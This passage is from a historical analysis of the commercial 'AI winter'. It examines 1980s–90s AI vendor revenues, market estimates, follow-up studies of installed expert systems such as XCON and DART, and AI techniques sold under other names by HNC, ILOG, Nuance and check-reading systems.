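
Government money mattered to most of these firms. Phillips writes that DARPA's research spending had accounted for a large part of the AI market, and that vendors with close ties to the leading laboratories found it hardest to survive on corporate customers alone. Symbolics also depended on government money, since many of its buyers worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program known as "Star Wars", and cared little about cost. Some of the vendors' losses came from cuts to the research funding of the laboratories they supplied, so the losses are not wholly independent evidence of a commercial winter.

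Companies that sold software for ordinary business computers did well in the same years. AICorp released an expert-system tool for IBM mainframes in 1988 and went public in June 1990, raising $21.4 million at a valuation of $80 million, about what IntelliCorp had been worth at its peak in 1986. A profile in Tech Monitor reported that the new tool had around 650 users and predicted further growth. Gensym, an even clearer example, was founded by the LMI team that had written an expert system for controlling industrial processes. The team left in 1986, shortly before LMI failed. Gensym went public in 1996, and by 1999 it had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million, well above IntelliCorp's $22 million in 1989.

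Sales of tools also grew, but by less than expected. Cutter Information Corp. estimated US sales of tools for workstations and the more powerful PCs at $23.5 million in 1988 and about $30 million in 1989. Sales of mainframe tools doubled from $11 million to $22 million, so the combined total grew by about half in a year. Both categories fell short of the newsletter's forecasts. Vendors sold 4,500 units of workstation and PC tools, against a forecast of 7,000. Several vendors had a worse year than they had planned for.

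The cheapest tools sold in large numbers but brought in little revenue. Paperback Software's VP-Expert doubled its total sales in 1989 to some 60,000 copies, so it sold about 30,000 that year. At the list price of $249, those would have brought in at most $7.5 million, and many buyers got a discount. Schools bought a large share, and many other buyers were only experimenting, so the number of copies sold is a poor guide to the number of working systems.

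These estimates are rough. The newsletter admitted to a "less than scientific methodology", which consisted mainly of asking vendors, and vendors that had had a bad year were reluctant to answer. It also had a reason to report growth, because its subscribers depended on expert systems having a future. But it openly reported missed forecasts and the disappearance of firms, which makes its finding of growth easier to believe.

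### Estimates of the whole market

Histories often repeat that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. The 1980 figure is plausible, given how few companies existed, but the 1988 figure is hard to reconcile with estimates from the time.

| Year | Estimate | What it counted | Lisp machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $74 million | Expert systems | Probably not |
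| 1986 | $200 million | Lisp machines | Nothing else |
| 1987 | $1 billion | Revenue of about 450 AI companies | Probably |
| 1990 | About $400 million | AI industry revenue, averaged from published figures | Unclear |
| 1993 | $900 million | AI software worldwide, including in-house development | No |
| 1993 | Just over $200 million | Sales and license fees of North American AI vendors | No |

The highest revenue figure for the 1980s, $1 billion, comes from Newquist, whose book *The Brain Makers* (1994) is also the main source for many later accounts of these companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Micro Expert Systems Hopes Artificial Intelligence Is a Smart Move* quoted the figure in December 1987, along with Newquist's remark that very few of the 450 companies were making money. The average revenue was a little over $2 million per company. Expert systems and Lisp machines together brought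 in less than $300 million by the estimates for 1985 and 1986, so the $1 billion must have included much else, perhaps robots, machine vision and contract research.

In 1986, published forecasts for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, five to thirty times the actual figure Phillips gives. Market researchers had been encouraging such hopes. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) headed one part of its summary "AI Market Exploding". The "billions by 1988" may well be a forecast that later writers mistook for a result, or a total that included a lot of ordinary computer equipment. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year, so none of these totals can be compared precisely.

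The most careful estimate, in the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, is $600 million for North America in 1993. Expert systems accounted for about $350 million of this, including $171 million of systems that companies developed for themselves and $150 million of systems that vendors sold. Natural language systems, including speech recognition, made up another $64 million. Everything else, apart from neural networks and fuzzy logic, came to less than $40 million. McKellar, in *Artificial intelligence*, lists robotics among the technologies covered by the department's worldwide total, but the North American figure can have included at most a small part of the robot industry.

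The department defined AI as software. Its best-known finding, that vendors' revenue more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, therefore appears to leave out the Lisp machine makers, which were the largest AI companies of the 1980s and the ones that did worst. Vendors sold just over $200 million in 1993, so if that was more than twice the 1988 figure, they sold at most about $100 million in 1988. Symbolics alone took in $81 million that year. Including it raises the 1988 total to about $180 million and cuts growth over the five years from more than 100% to little more than 10%, ignoring whatever Symbolics still sold while in bankruptcy. In 1986, the market for Lisp machines alone was worth about $200 million, as much as all the vendors' software sales in 1993, and prices in general rose by about 30% between those years.

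Starting from 1988 also makes growth look stronger, because several vendors were then at or near their lowest point. The department relied partly on a questionnaire, which only firms still in business could answer. If the growth figure is based on their replies, the 1988 base omits the sales of every vendor that had since closed. The department says vendors "came and went by the dozens" in those years, so this survivorship bias could be substantial.

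Some bias ran the other way, since a firm could also drop out of the count by succeeding. Gary Hendrix founded Symantec on AI research, and its first big product, Q&A, was a database program that answered questions in English. Hendrix told the Computer History Museum meeting that profits from Q&A paid for a move into other software and eventually into computer security. Symantec therefore left the AI industry without failing, though its later sales were not AI sales by any reasonable definition.

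The vendors lost money overall even though their revenue grew. The department found that four publicly held AI vendors lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million from 1988 to 1993, or 22 cents on every dollar of sales. A separate group of vendors that answered its survey lost less, $11 million on revenue of $224 million from 1989 to 1992, and made a profit only in 1990.

### How long the slump lasted

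The profit in 1990 fits other signs of a recovery between two separate slumps. IntelliCorp's head in Britain told Tech Monitor about an "AI winter of 1987" followed by something of a boom in 1988. Cutter Information Corp. thought expert systems were in their best shape for three years at the start of 1990, and investors were willing to buy AICorp's shares that summer.

The second slump hit different companies. Large customers standardized on mainframe tools in 1989, then began to move their computing to networks of smaller machines. The Commerce Department attributed much of its survey respondents' losses to the collapse of the mainframe business. In 1992, AICorp merged with Aion, its direct competitor in mainframe tools. At about the same time, IntelliCorp's business declined and Carnegie Group lost defense work. Like the Lisp machine makers before them, the mainframe vendors depended on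 a type of computer that customers were leaving.

There was a commercial winter, but it was uneven. Lisp machine makers' sales began to fall in 1986 or 1987 and never recovered. The drop was steep in absolute terms, which fits the standard account. The leading tool vendors had a severe slump in 1987–88, a partial recovery, and another bad spell from about 1991, and they lost money through most of the period. Teknowledge's revenue clearly fell, while IntelliCorp's was about the same in 1989 as two years earlier. Vendors of software for ordinary computers mostly saw sales grow more slowly than they had hoped. Sun, IBM and DEC showed no sign of an AI winter in their AI-related sales.

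Phillips found that most financiers still avoided companies described as "artificial intelligence" in the early 1990s, even though AI vendors' software revenue was rising. Patrick Winston, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded a scheduling company called Ascent Technology in 1986. Ascent grew without venture capital, and Phillips suspects that Winston's background may have put investors off. Its customers included Delta Air Lines, which by Phillips's account was saving $50,000 to $100,000 a day with Ascent's software at its Atlanta hub.

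## Follow-up studies of installed systems

When an expert-system vendor went bankrupt, its customers still had the programs they had built with its tools. The winter was mainly a crisis for sellers if companies kept running those programs, but if they switched them off, buyers had given up too. Sales figures don't show which happened, so a few researchers checked whether the installed systems were still in use.

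### Gill's telephone survey

In the main study, *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), T. Grandon Gill traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalog and gathered details on each. Companies had built these systems in the early and mid-1980s. By 1992 they had abandoned most of them or let them fall into disuse, but about a third were still thriving.

Those five years cover the worst of the vendors' troubles, so the result seems to support the standard account, but Gill's explanation fits it less well. Most of the short-lived systems had apparently met their technical and economic objectives. They fell out of use because users did not accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted.

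These causes may not be purely organizational. An expert system's rules often made sense mainly to the person who wrote them, so when that person left, colleagues could not safely change them and the advice slowly went out of date. One could call this either a staffing problem or a defect in a technology that depended on its author staying. The answers may also be biased, since anyone who had helped build a system would probably rather blame a reorganization than the program.

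Companies retire ordinary software too, so a survival rate of one in three is not necessarily low. If they drop 20% of their programs each year, about a third are left after five years, and expert systems did no worse than the rest. If they drop only 10% a year, 59% are left, and expert systems did much worse. Gill followed only expert systems, so the survey doesn't show which is the case. A fair test would compare them with ordinary programs of the same age and size in the same companies.

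The choice of systems also affects the survival rate. A catalog of commercial applications mostly contains systems that somebody wanted to publicize. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe Gill's sample as systems "initially reported as successes". Unreported systems may have done worse. But Gill writes that many well-publicized applications had turned out to be pure hype, and any of those in the sample would have lowered the survival rate without telling us much about systems that people used.

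### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues also describe a few systems in much more detail. From 1986, a group at Nokia Research Center built expert systems for the company and its main customers, and the three authors had worked on them. The table shows what had happened to the eight most important systems by about 2002.

| System | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Sold by an independent company as Design++ |
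| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Graphical interface still in use within another package |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Sold by an independent company from 1992, later use uncertain |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use only, ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Production use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Production use until about 1992 |
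| DXLib | Searching technical documents | Still in production use |
| MATIAS | Analyzing farm-loan applications | Production use at a Finnish bank, probably continuing |

Three of the eight systems were definitely still in use, at least in part, and two more may have been. This is a better record than Gill's, over a much longer period. But Nurminen and colleagues picked the group's "most influential and widely used" systems, so this is weak evidence about the average expert system, even at Nokia.

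The histories of the surviving systems are more useful than a count of them. NICAD was first used to design boilers for the paper industry, which contain thousands of components and hundreds of kilometers of pipe. It worked like a three-dimensional spreadsheet, so when an engineer changed one measurement, the program adjusted everything that depended on it. Its developers wrote it with IntelliCorp's KEE on a Symbolics machine, then moved it to C on Sun workstations and later to Windows. IntelliCorp and Symbolics both lost a user through these moves, although the system remained in use.

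In other cases the product outlived its AI components. RFT originally had three parts: a graphical editor for circuit diagrams, a layer of rules that hid the details of several awkward design tools from engineers, and a set of design rules that Nokia had collected from experienced engineers. The group found the design rules fairly easy to prototype but extremely difficult to keep up to date. The layer confused people by hiding too much, and only the editor lasted. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but most users preferred to move the tasks around by hand.

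A follow-up survey could reasonably count both systems as surviving expert systems, although people had largely stopped using the expert part. *Expert systems usage* (Gill, 1996) offers a possible reason. Research on job design suggests that people care about feeling in control of a task as well as about speed and accuracy, so they may not use a program that takes decisions away from them, even if its decisions are good.

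Technical faults were more prominent in the Nokia cases than in Gill's survey. CabCon's rules could not produce enough of the cable structures that customers wanted, and designers found its proposals clumsy to correct without a graphical interface. RFT depended on Lisp and therefore needed expensive workstations, which was one reason it never spread widely. DXCON, however, fell out of use for entirely organizational reasons. Although some of its operations took half an hour, Nokia staff configured several hundred deliveries with it and stopped only when the company's business in fixed telephone exchanges declined. A survey would correctly record DXCON as having fallen into disuse, but that description would leave out the roughly seven years in which it did its job.

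Studies at other companies had different results on whether support from managers helped expert systems succeed. Nurminen and colleagues summarize a 1996 study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, which found no evidence that it did. A 1995 comparison of three successes and three failures found that it helped. Most of the DuPont systems were very small and written by one person, so they may have needed little from management.

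### XCON and the Authorizer's Assistant

XCON was far larger than anything at DuPont. DEC sold VAX computers as collections of parts. A typical order had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and many rules governed how they fit together. DEC had tried and failed to write conventional programs for the job. XCON took a customer's order, added any parts the machine needed to work, and drew diagrams showing where each part belonged.

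XCON worked in many small steps. For example, if a disk drive was still unconnected and a suitable cable had room for it, a rule had the program connect the two. The rules usually determined the next step, so XCON rarely had to try alternatives and avoided the combinatorial explosion that had held back theorem-proving programs.

DEC's internal systems needed constant maintenance because each new product brought new parts and new rules. In 1989, 59 technical staff looked after these systems, which was a burden but probably a worthwhile one. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, including overheads, the total was $5.9 million. DEC claimed to save $40 million a year, which would have covered that even if the true savings were only a sixth as large.

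The savings are hard to check because they depend on what DEC would have done without XCON, and DEC had reason to present the system favorably. The calculation suggests why XCON was a poor model for other companies, since a manufacturer that saved a tenth as much with the same staff would have lost money every year.

XCON was useful only while DEC sold the machines whose rules it contained, and Compaq bought DEC in 1998. The type of program lasted longer than the example. Doyle, Dean and colleagues (1996), in *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, describe design and configuration systems as a large class in everyday use, and mention two at AT&T that processed orders worth billions of dollars. (That is the value of the orders. What the programs added to it would be a far smaller sum.)

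American Express used its Authorizer's Assistant to advise the employees who decided whether to approve unusual card purchases. Like many expert systems, it could explain its recommendations. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) reports that monitoring showed new users took a while to start reading the explanations, then read them often, and eventually stopped, presumably because they had learned all they could from them. People may stop using a whole system for the same reason.

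If a program trains its users so well that they no longer need it, the company has had its money's worth, but the program still counts as a failure in a survival rate. I doubt that many of Gill's abandoned systems were abandoned for this reason.

### DART and the thirty-year payback

The largest claim for any installed AI system, found in popular accounts, is that DART, the US military's transport scheduler, repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. US forces used DART during the Gulf War of 1990–91 to plan the movement of troops, vehicles, food and ammunition from Europe to Saudi Arabia.

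The claim about DART's savings goes back at least to the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which Charles dates to August 1994. According to its executive summary, DART alone "reportedly more than offset" all the money DARPA had put into AI research over the previous 30 years. The summary gives no figure or source for the savings.

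The claim then became broader. In *Smart Planning*, Tate (1996) cites the Commerce Department as saying that DART had paid back all US government investment in AI over 30 years, which would include spending by the National Science Foundation and every other agency. The word "reportedly" no longer appears. Tate was introducing the work of the research program that had produced DART, so the setting was not neutral. Later retellings add that the repayment was complete by 1995.

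The claim is hard to believe without evidence because the sums are so large. The Commerce Department put Defense Department spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994, and DARPA had supported the field since the agency's early days. DARPA must have spent at least several hundred million dollars on AI over thirty years. DART would have had to save that much mostly in one deployment. American forces began moving to the Gulf in August 1990, but the military didn't ask for a prototype until November and got it about eight weeks later.

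The more modest claim that the scheduler repaid the cost of the planning program is easier to accept. Tate puts the cost of the whole program, from 1989 to 1998, at about $66 million. A scheduler that prevented a few serious mistakes in such a large deployment could conceivably have saved that much.

Victor Reis, who directed DARPA during the war, discussed the agency's part in it at length in an interview for DARPA (2007). Reis described infrared beacons that marked American vehicles as friendly, which DARPA had designed and produced in ten days, and a computer simulation of a real tank battle. DART did not come up, even when Reis listed the wartime response among the achievements of those years. Reis admitted knowing little about computing on arrival and may have had other favorites. Still, it would be odd for the agency's director to leave out a program that had just paid for thirty years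 of research.

None of this means that DART failed. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack 1992) documented the system for DARPA in December 1992, almost two years after the war, so the agency had not dropped it when the war ended. The Commerce Department's claim for another military system, AALPS, is much easier to assess. AALPS helped planners load cargo aircraft without upsetting their balance, and the department said it cut the time to prepare and change a load plan from about a week to about an hour.

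These military systems also point to a gap in the commercial surveys. The Commerce Department called the Defense Department by far the largest single user of AI in the world, but found that nobody kept comprehensive statistics on the government's use of it.

### Success stories and survivorship bias

Most of the other evidence about installed systems comes from the people who built them. AAAI's annual conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence published developers' accounts of systems in use, and Doyle and colleagues referred readers to its proceedings for more examples of the field's "current successes". The accounts are good evidence that particular systems worked, but it is hard to judge the typical system from them because developers had little reason to write papers about programs that had failed.

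They also tend to come early in a system's life. Nurminen and colleagues complain that published descriptions usually cover prototypes or systems that have been in use for only a short time, and so miss the problems that appear later. For example, *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* reports that a system at the British credit card company Barclaycard identified 11 frauds in its first seven days, saving an average of £400 per card. Saving £4,400 in a week was an encouraging start, but it does not show whether anyone was still using the system two years later.

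Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be counted. Suppose companies built 900 expert systems in 1987 and 300 were still running in 1992. If a 1992 conference invited papers on working systems, every speaker would truthfully report a success, and the audience would hear nothing about the other 600. The same bias arises when a historian of the period interviews people who still work with expert systems.

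Counts of published reports can also include systems that companies had since dropped. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers had come out since 1986. This shows that people kept writing about working systems after the vendors got into trouble. But the reports establish only that each system was in use when somebody described it, possibly years before the survey. If companies dropped systems at the rate implied by Gill's study, only about a third of those described in 1988 would still have been running in 1993.

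John Durkin's *Expert Systems: Catalog of Applications* (1993) raises the same difficulty for counts of systems built. A catalog of applications records what people have built, and a system stays on the list after its owner switches it off. The total can therefore rise while the number of systems in use falls.

Estimates of the number of expert systems in use are rough. In the mid-1980s the usual figure for industry was several hundred. At the start of 1990 Cutter Information Corp. put the American total at several hundred larger systems and several thousand smaller ones. AAAI's *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994) referred to "the few thousand" expert systems used in industry. AAAI was then asking ARPA to fund more research and had no obvious reason to choose a low number.

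These figures count a program that one person wrote in a few weeks the same as XCON. Taken at face value, they suggest rapid growth in the late 1980s and little change after that. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, whose survey began as work for the government's Alvey program, found that the systems in operation were relatively simple and that some famous names had delivered none. Much of the growth was probably in small, simple systems.

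If several thousand small systems were in operation, some of them built with other tools, then the great majority of the 60,000 copies of VP-Expert had not produced a system in regular use.

Gill's survey follows only systems that existed by 1987, so it cannot show whether the total number in use was growing. If 900 systems were in use that year and 300 of them survived to 1992, companies would have needed more than 600 newer systems by then for the total to have grown. The survey did not count newer systems.

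Suppose 3,000 expert systems were in use at the start of 1990 and companies dropped 20% of them each year. About 1,200 would be left four years later. To keep the total at 3,000, companies would have had to replace the abandoned systems with about 600 new ones every year during the supposed winter. The Commerce Department's estimate that companies developed $171 million worth of expert systems for themselves in 1993 makes that rate plausible.

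## Sales of AI techniques under other names

Some AI software was sold by companies that did not call themselves AI companies. The strongest revisionist claim is that these sales made up for what the Lisp machine makers and expert-system vendors lost. This claim can be checked against the published accounts of three companies, which cover parts of the 1990s. HNC Software detected card fraud with neural networks, ILOG sold software for applying rules and solving scheduling problems, and Nuance sold speech recognition. A fourth case is bank check readers built on Yann LeCun's neural networks, which banks used heavily but for which nobody reported separate revenue.

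### Four tests of continuity

A product isn't relabelled AI merely because it is clever, or because its maker once employed an AI researcher. Four kinds of continuity would be better evidence:

- Same method: the product depends on a technique that AI researchers developed.
- Same people: those who built it had worked on AI before.
- Same code: it contains software written for an earlier AI product or research project.
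- Same customers: the buyers had previously bought products sold as AI.

A product counts as AI sold under another name only if it uses an AI method. The people and code behind it help to trace its origins, especially when the company keeps its methods secret. Its customers' past spending shows whether its sales are new demand for AI. Suppose a bank stops spending $500,000 a year on expert-system tools and spends it on AI-based fraud-detection software instead. The sale has moved from one AI vendor to another, and the bank's demand for AI is unchanged. If the bank had never bought AI before, the fraud software is new business, and the tool vendors' losses elsewhere were real losses of demand.

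### HNC and card fraud

HNC's founders came across neural networks in the mid-1980s at TRW, an aerospace company. They raised about $500,000 and looked for commercial uses for what an HNC executive later called "early artificial intelligence work" (Fair Isaac, *HNC Software Webcast*, 2002). From 1986 HNC sold neural network tools and contract work. In 1992 it tried the technique on credit card fraud, which led to a product called Falcon.

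Falcon kept a profile of each cardholder's usual spending and compared every new transaction with it. For example, someone who normally spent $40 at a time in local supermarkets might appear to be buying three $900 cameras abroad within an hour. Falcon's network multiplied each fact about the purchase by a weight, added up the results, passed the sums through further layers of the same kind, and produced a score for how likely fraud was. A bank could then refuse a suspicious purchase before the buyer left the shop. HNC trained the network on past transactions already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. Training went through millions of records hundreds or thousands of times, which took so much computing that HNC built its own circuit boards for it.

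HNC's revenue rose from $29.8 million in 1994 to $178.6 million in 1998, or about 56% a year, according to HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1999). HNC made a profit in each of those years, unlike most of the AI vendors of the 1980s. The revenue totals include sales by three software companies that HNC bought in 1996 and 1997, even for the years before it bought them. The table divides the revenue by product, using the percentages that HNC published.

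| Revenue ($ million) | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (card fraud) | 14.9 | 18.2 | 25.9 |
| CRLink (review of medical bills) | 17.6 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| Retek Merchandising System (stock control for retailers) | 9.7 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Everything else | 29.2 | 47.9 | 90.7 |
| Total | 71.4 | 113.7 | 178.6 |

HNC gained CRLink and the Retek system through acquisitions. CRLink helped insurers check the medical bills of injured workers against state fee schedules, and the Retek system kept track of a retailer's merchandise. Neither depended on neural networks in any obvious way, so counting all of HNC's revenue as AI revenue would overstate the AI share several times over.

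Counting only Falcon understates HNC's AI revenue, because HNC also sold ProfitMax, which used neural networks to predict how profitable each card account would be. HNC didn't publish ProfitMax's sales. Its financial products together brought in about $45 million in 1998, roughly a quarter of its revenue, but some of them used little or no AI. A reasonable range for HNC's AI revenue that year is $26 million to $45 million. That range excludes HNC's text-analysis software, which grew out of research contracts with the Defense Department.

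HNC described its business as "predictive software solutions", but it told investors that Falcon was based on neural networks and explained how it trained them. Its customers heard the same thing. *Sifting Out Possible Fraud* (1998), a trade notice in Bankers' Hotline about a related HNC product, mentioned the product's "powerful neural network-based profiling software". Banks that bought Falcon knew they were buying a neural network, whether or not they thought of it as AI.

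Official statistics were less informative because the industry codes had no category for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission's index page for HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1998) lists the company under prepackaged software, so anyone who relied on the codes to find AI companies would have missed HNC even if it hid nothing.

HNC is also a poor example of an old AI business surviving under a new name, because it had never sold Lisp machines or expert-system tools, and Falcon did not exist when the market for them collapsed. Its history is better evidence that another branch of AI research found its own market a few years later. In 2002 the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac agreed to buy HNC in a deal that HNC's lawyers, Fenwick & West, valued at about $810 million. By then Falcon covered more than 400 million cards.

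### ILOG's rules and constraints

ILOG fits the revisionist story much more closely. It was spun off in 1987 from INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. Pierre Haren, a founder and its longtime chief executive, recalled in *ILOG* (2009) that the name stood for "Intelligence LOGicielle", roughly "software intelligence". He had spent four years at INRIA running a project on expert-system shells, which are expert systems without the rules, which customers add themselves. Patrick Albert, another founder, had run the department for such shells at the computer maker Bull.

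ILOG shipped its first products, written in Lisp, in 1988. In about 1992 it began moving them to C++, a language common in ordinary business software, and by the year to June 1997 C++ products brought in 98% of revenue. *ILOG* (Georges, 1996), an article from inside the company, described the C++ components as an addition to its earlier success with "Lisp-based and AI-inspired products". A later article by Georges, *ILOG, dedicated to Enhancing Efficiency in the Engineering of Software*, said the company's effort had "turned to" C++ components, so the AI products had become part of its past. Tech Monitor introduced ILOG simply as a "French C++ tools developer".

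ILOG's most distinctive product, Solver, used constraint programming, a method that goes back to AI work in the early 1970s on interpreting line drawings of blocks. The user lists the decisions to be made, the options for each, and the conditions that the decisions must satisfy together. The program uses each condition to rule out options.

Suppose an airport has to find gates for three flights. Flight A is a large aircraft that fits only at gate 1. Flight B can use gate 1 or 2, but it is on the ground at the same time as A, so the program strikes out gate 1 and puts B at gate 2. Flight C can use gate 2 or 3 and overlaps with B, which leaves gate 3. The program has found the answer without trying any wrong combinations. In harder cases it runs out of options to strike out, so it guesses and backs up if the guess fails. Striking out options early often delays the combinatorial explosion that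 troubled Lighthill long enough for the program to be useful, though it doesn't eliminate the problem.

Singapore's aviation authority used Solver for this task. Solver took six minutes to allocate gates and luggage belts for an average day's 400 flights, and less than 30 seconds to react to a late change, according to ILOG's *Amendment No. 1 to Form 20-F*, its annual report for the year to June 1997. Whirlpool used Solver to plan production at eight factories as part of an effort to cut its response time to orders from four weeks to five days. ILOG chose these examples to impress investors, so they are weak evidence about the average customer. But they show that large organizations used constraint programming for important work in the middle of what Haigh considers a two-decade slump.

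ILOG's revenue grew from $8.2 million in the year to June 1993 to $33.3 million four years later, or about 42% a year. Tech Monitor reported revenue of $63.7 million for the year to June 1999. But ILOG lost money in four of the five years to 1997 and made an operating loss again in 1999. It also depended on public funds from the European Union and French agencies, which paid for $2.3 million of the $5.2 million it spent on research and development in 1995 and $2.5 million of the $7.0 million it spent in 1996.

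Although two expert-system specialists had founded ILOG, a fast-growing software company, more than half of its software sales had nothing to do with AI. Views, a library for drawing maps, charts and diagrams on a screen, earned about 55% of license fees in 1997. Views and Solver together earned more than 80%, so Solver's share was about a quarter. The remainder, less than 20%, included Rules, the product closest to an expert system, which ILOG had licensed from another company.

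In August 1997 ILOG bought CPLEX, a maker of software for linear programming, a method from the applied mathematics of the 1940s. It sold CPLEX alongside Solver as "resource optimization", so part of its revenue no longer came from AI alone. Rules also became a major product. ILOG's *Form 20-F* for the year to June 2000 presented Rules as an engine for "business rules" in online commerce. ILOG reported that by fiscal 2008 business rules earned 43% of license and maintenance revenue, optimization 39%, and visualization only 18%. An analyst quoted in IT Pro's *IBM adds to software stable with Ilog buy* thought IBM had bought the company mainly for its rules engine.

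The central technique of the expert system therefore became a good business under another name, but only long after the original vendors had failed.

ILOG's change of vocabulary may not have been pure marketing. Customers in 1997 were buying a component that their own programmers could build into an ordinary C++ program, which was different from a Lisp expert-system shell. ILOG also kept much of the old language. In the 1997 report, it called Solver "constraint-based reasoning" and said that Rules could be used to build "intelligent agents", terms that a reader who knew AI would have recognized.

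### Nuance and the talking telephone

Speech recognition is the simplest of these cases, because the AI technique was most of the product. The research institute SRI set up Nuance to sell technology from its speech laboratory. In 1996 the stockbroker Charles Schwab used SRI's software to give customers share prices over the telephone, which SRI describes as the first use of such software by a major corporation.

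Speech recognizers of this period mostly worked by comparing probabilities, much as IBM's research system had. The program estimated how well the sound matched each possible sentence and how likely callers were to say that sentence, then multiplied the two. Suppose a caller's words match "a hundred chairs" with a score of 0.4 and "a hundred shares" with a score of 0.3. Callers to a stockbroker might say the first phrase once in 10,000 calls and the second once in 100. The products are 0.00004 and 0.003, so the program chooses "shares". Restricting the subject of the call made the problem much easier than transcribing free conversation.

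When Nuance's shares went on sale in 2000, RCR Wireless reported that the company had revenue of $11.8 million in 1998 and $19.6 million in 1999. Its losses grew faster, from $6.9 million to $18.5 million, so in 1999 it lost 94 cents for every dollar of sales. More than 150 companies had licensed the software by then. These figures are evidence of demand, but at prices far too low to cover the company's costs.

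On the inside cover of its *Prospectus* (2000), Nuance called its product a "voice interface software platform" and printed a conversation in which a caller buys IBM shares from a computer. Nuance doesn't seem to have been concealing the AI, since the product's whole appeal was that a machine could understand speech. The Commerce Department had also counted speech recognition as AI in its 1993 estimate. Sales like Nuance's were missing from the usual account of the winter mainly because that account was about other companies.

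The $19.7 billion that Microsoft agreed to pay for Nuance in 2021 is no guide to the AI market of the 1990s. SRI International (2021) congratulated its "early spinoff", but the company Microsoft was buying had taken the Nuance name after a merger in 2005 and did far more business than the original Nuance.

### Check readers without a price

LeCun's check readers originated at AT&T Bell Laboratories as the second winter was setting in. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, describes an early project there that combined neural networks with older methods to read handwritten digits from real US mail. LeCun joined the laboratory in 1988 and developed the convolutional network there. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, perhaps five pixels by five, across the image. A grid that responds to a vertical stroke will find one anywhere,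 so the network doesn't have to learn the same stroke separately for each position.

Reading the amount on a check is harder than reading single digits because handwritten characters run together. A scrawled "13" might also be read as a B. The program therefore split the writing in several ways, used the network to score the possible characters in each piece, and picked the best reading of the whole amount. Its designers trained these steps together, so a wrong amount led to corrections throughout the system, not just in the part that recognized characters.

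LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported that the system was in commercial use and read several million checks a day. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, a slightly earlier paper by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, gave the figure as millions a month. Both figures are vague, but if they are roughly right, use must have grown many times over within about a year.

The usual claim is larger. According to a biographical note at Active Archives, adapted from Wikipedia, the equipment maker NCR and other companies deployed the system widely, and it read over 10% of all US checks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Americans wrote roughly 40 billion checks a year at the time, so 10% would be about 11 million a day. That is high for "several million", though not impossible if use kept growing after 1998.

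None of this produced visible AI revenue, because banks were buying check-processing equipment and the neural network was one part of it. Suppose the machines read 5 million checks a day and saved one cent of a clerk's time on each. That would have saved $50,000 a day, or $12.5 million over 250 working days. The equipment maker might have kept some of that through higher prices, but no company's accounts would have listed it under neural networks.

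Check readers are therefore the best evidence that AI techniques were used, but they provide almost no evidence about sales. They are also an awkward example of relabelling, because character recognition was already an established data-processing product and kept its name when the technique inside it changed. The researchers were open about their methods and listed "neural networks" and "machine learning" among the keywords of the 1998 paper.

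The table applies the four tests to each case.

| Case | Same method | Same people | Same code | Same customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNC's Falcon | Yes | Yes, a neural network company from the start | Unclear, new product in 1992 | Probably not |
| ILOG's Solver and Rules | Yes | Yes, expert-system specialists | Mostly not: C++ replaced Lisp, and Rules came from outside | Unclear |
| Nuance | Yes | Probably, as an SRI spin-off | Probably, since SRI's technology was its foundation | Probably not |
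| Check readers | Yes | Partly, from the same laboratory | Unclear | Not for AI, though banks had bought character recognition |

All four cases pass on method, and the evidence on people is fairly good, but there is no good evidence in any of them that the customers had moved over from the expert-system vendors. The AI business of the 1980s therefore seems to have shrunk while other businesses from the same research field grew, rather than continuing under other names. ILOG may be a partial exception, since it had sold Lisp products and could have taken some of those customers to C++.

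### How much of the revenue counts as AI

Whether the new sales made up for the lost ones depends on the attribution share, *a*, which is the fraction of the new sales credited to AI. Suppose sales of products labelled as AI fall from 100 to 60, while sales of products that contain AI under other names rise from zero to 90. The total at the end is 60 + 90*a*, which exceeds the original 100 only if *a* is greater than 40/90, or about 44%.

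Whether there was a winter depends heavily on this share, so two people could agree on every sale and still reach different conclusions. At a share of 100%, the AI market has grown by half, from 100 to 150. It has shrunk to 82.5 at 25%, and to 69 at 10%, which is Chandrasekaran's figure for the AI in a useful system.

A rough share can be calculated for the three companies with accounts. The narrow count below includes Falcon, Solver and all of Nuance. The broad count includes all of HNC's financial products and everything at ILOG except Views. In both counts, ILOG's service revenue is assumed to divide in the same proportions as its license fees.

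| Company and year | Total revenue ($ million) | AI, narrow count | AI, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNC, 1998 | 178.6 | 26 | 45 |
| ILOG, year to June 1997 | 33.3 | 8 | 15 |
| Nuance, 1998 | 11.8 | 12 | 12 |
| Together | 223.7 | 46 | 72 |

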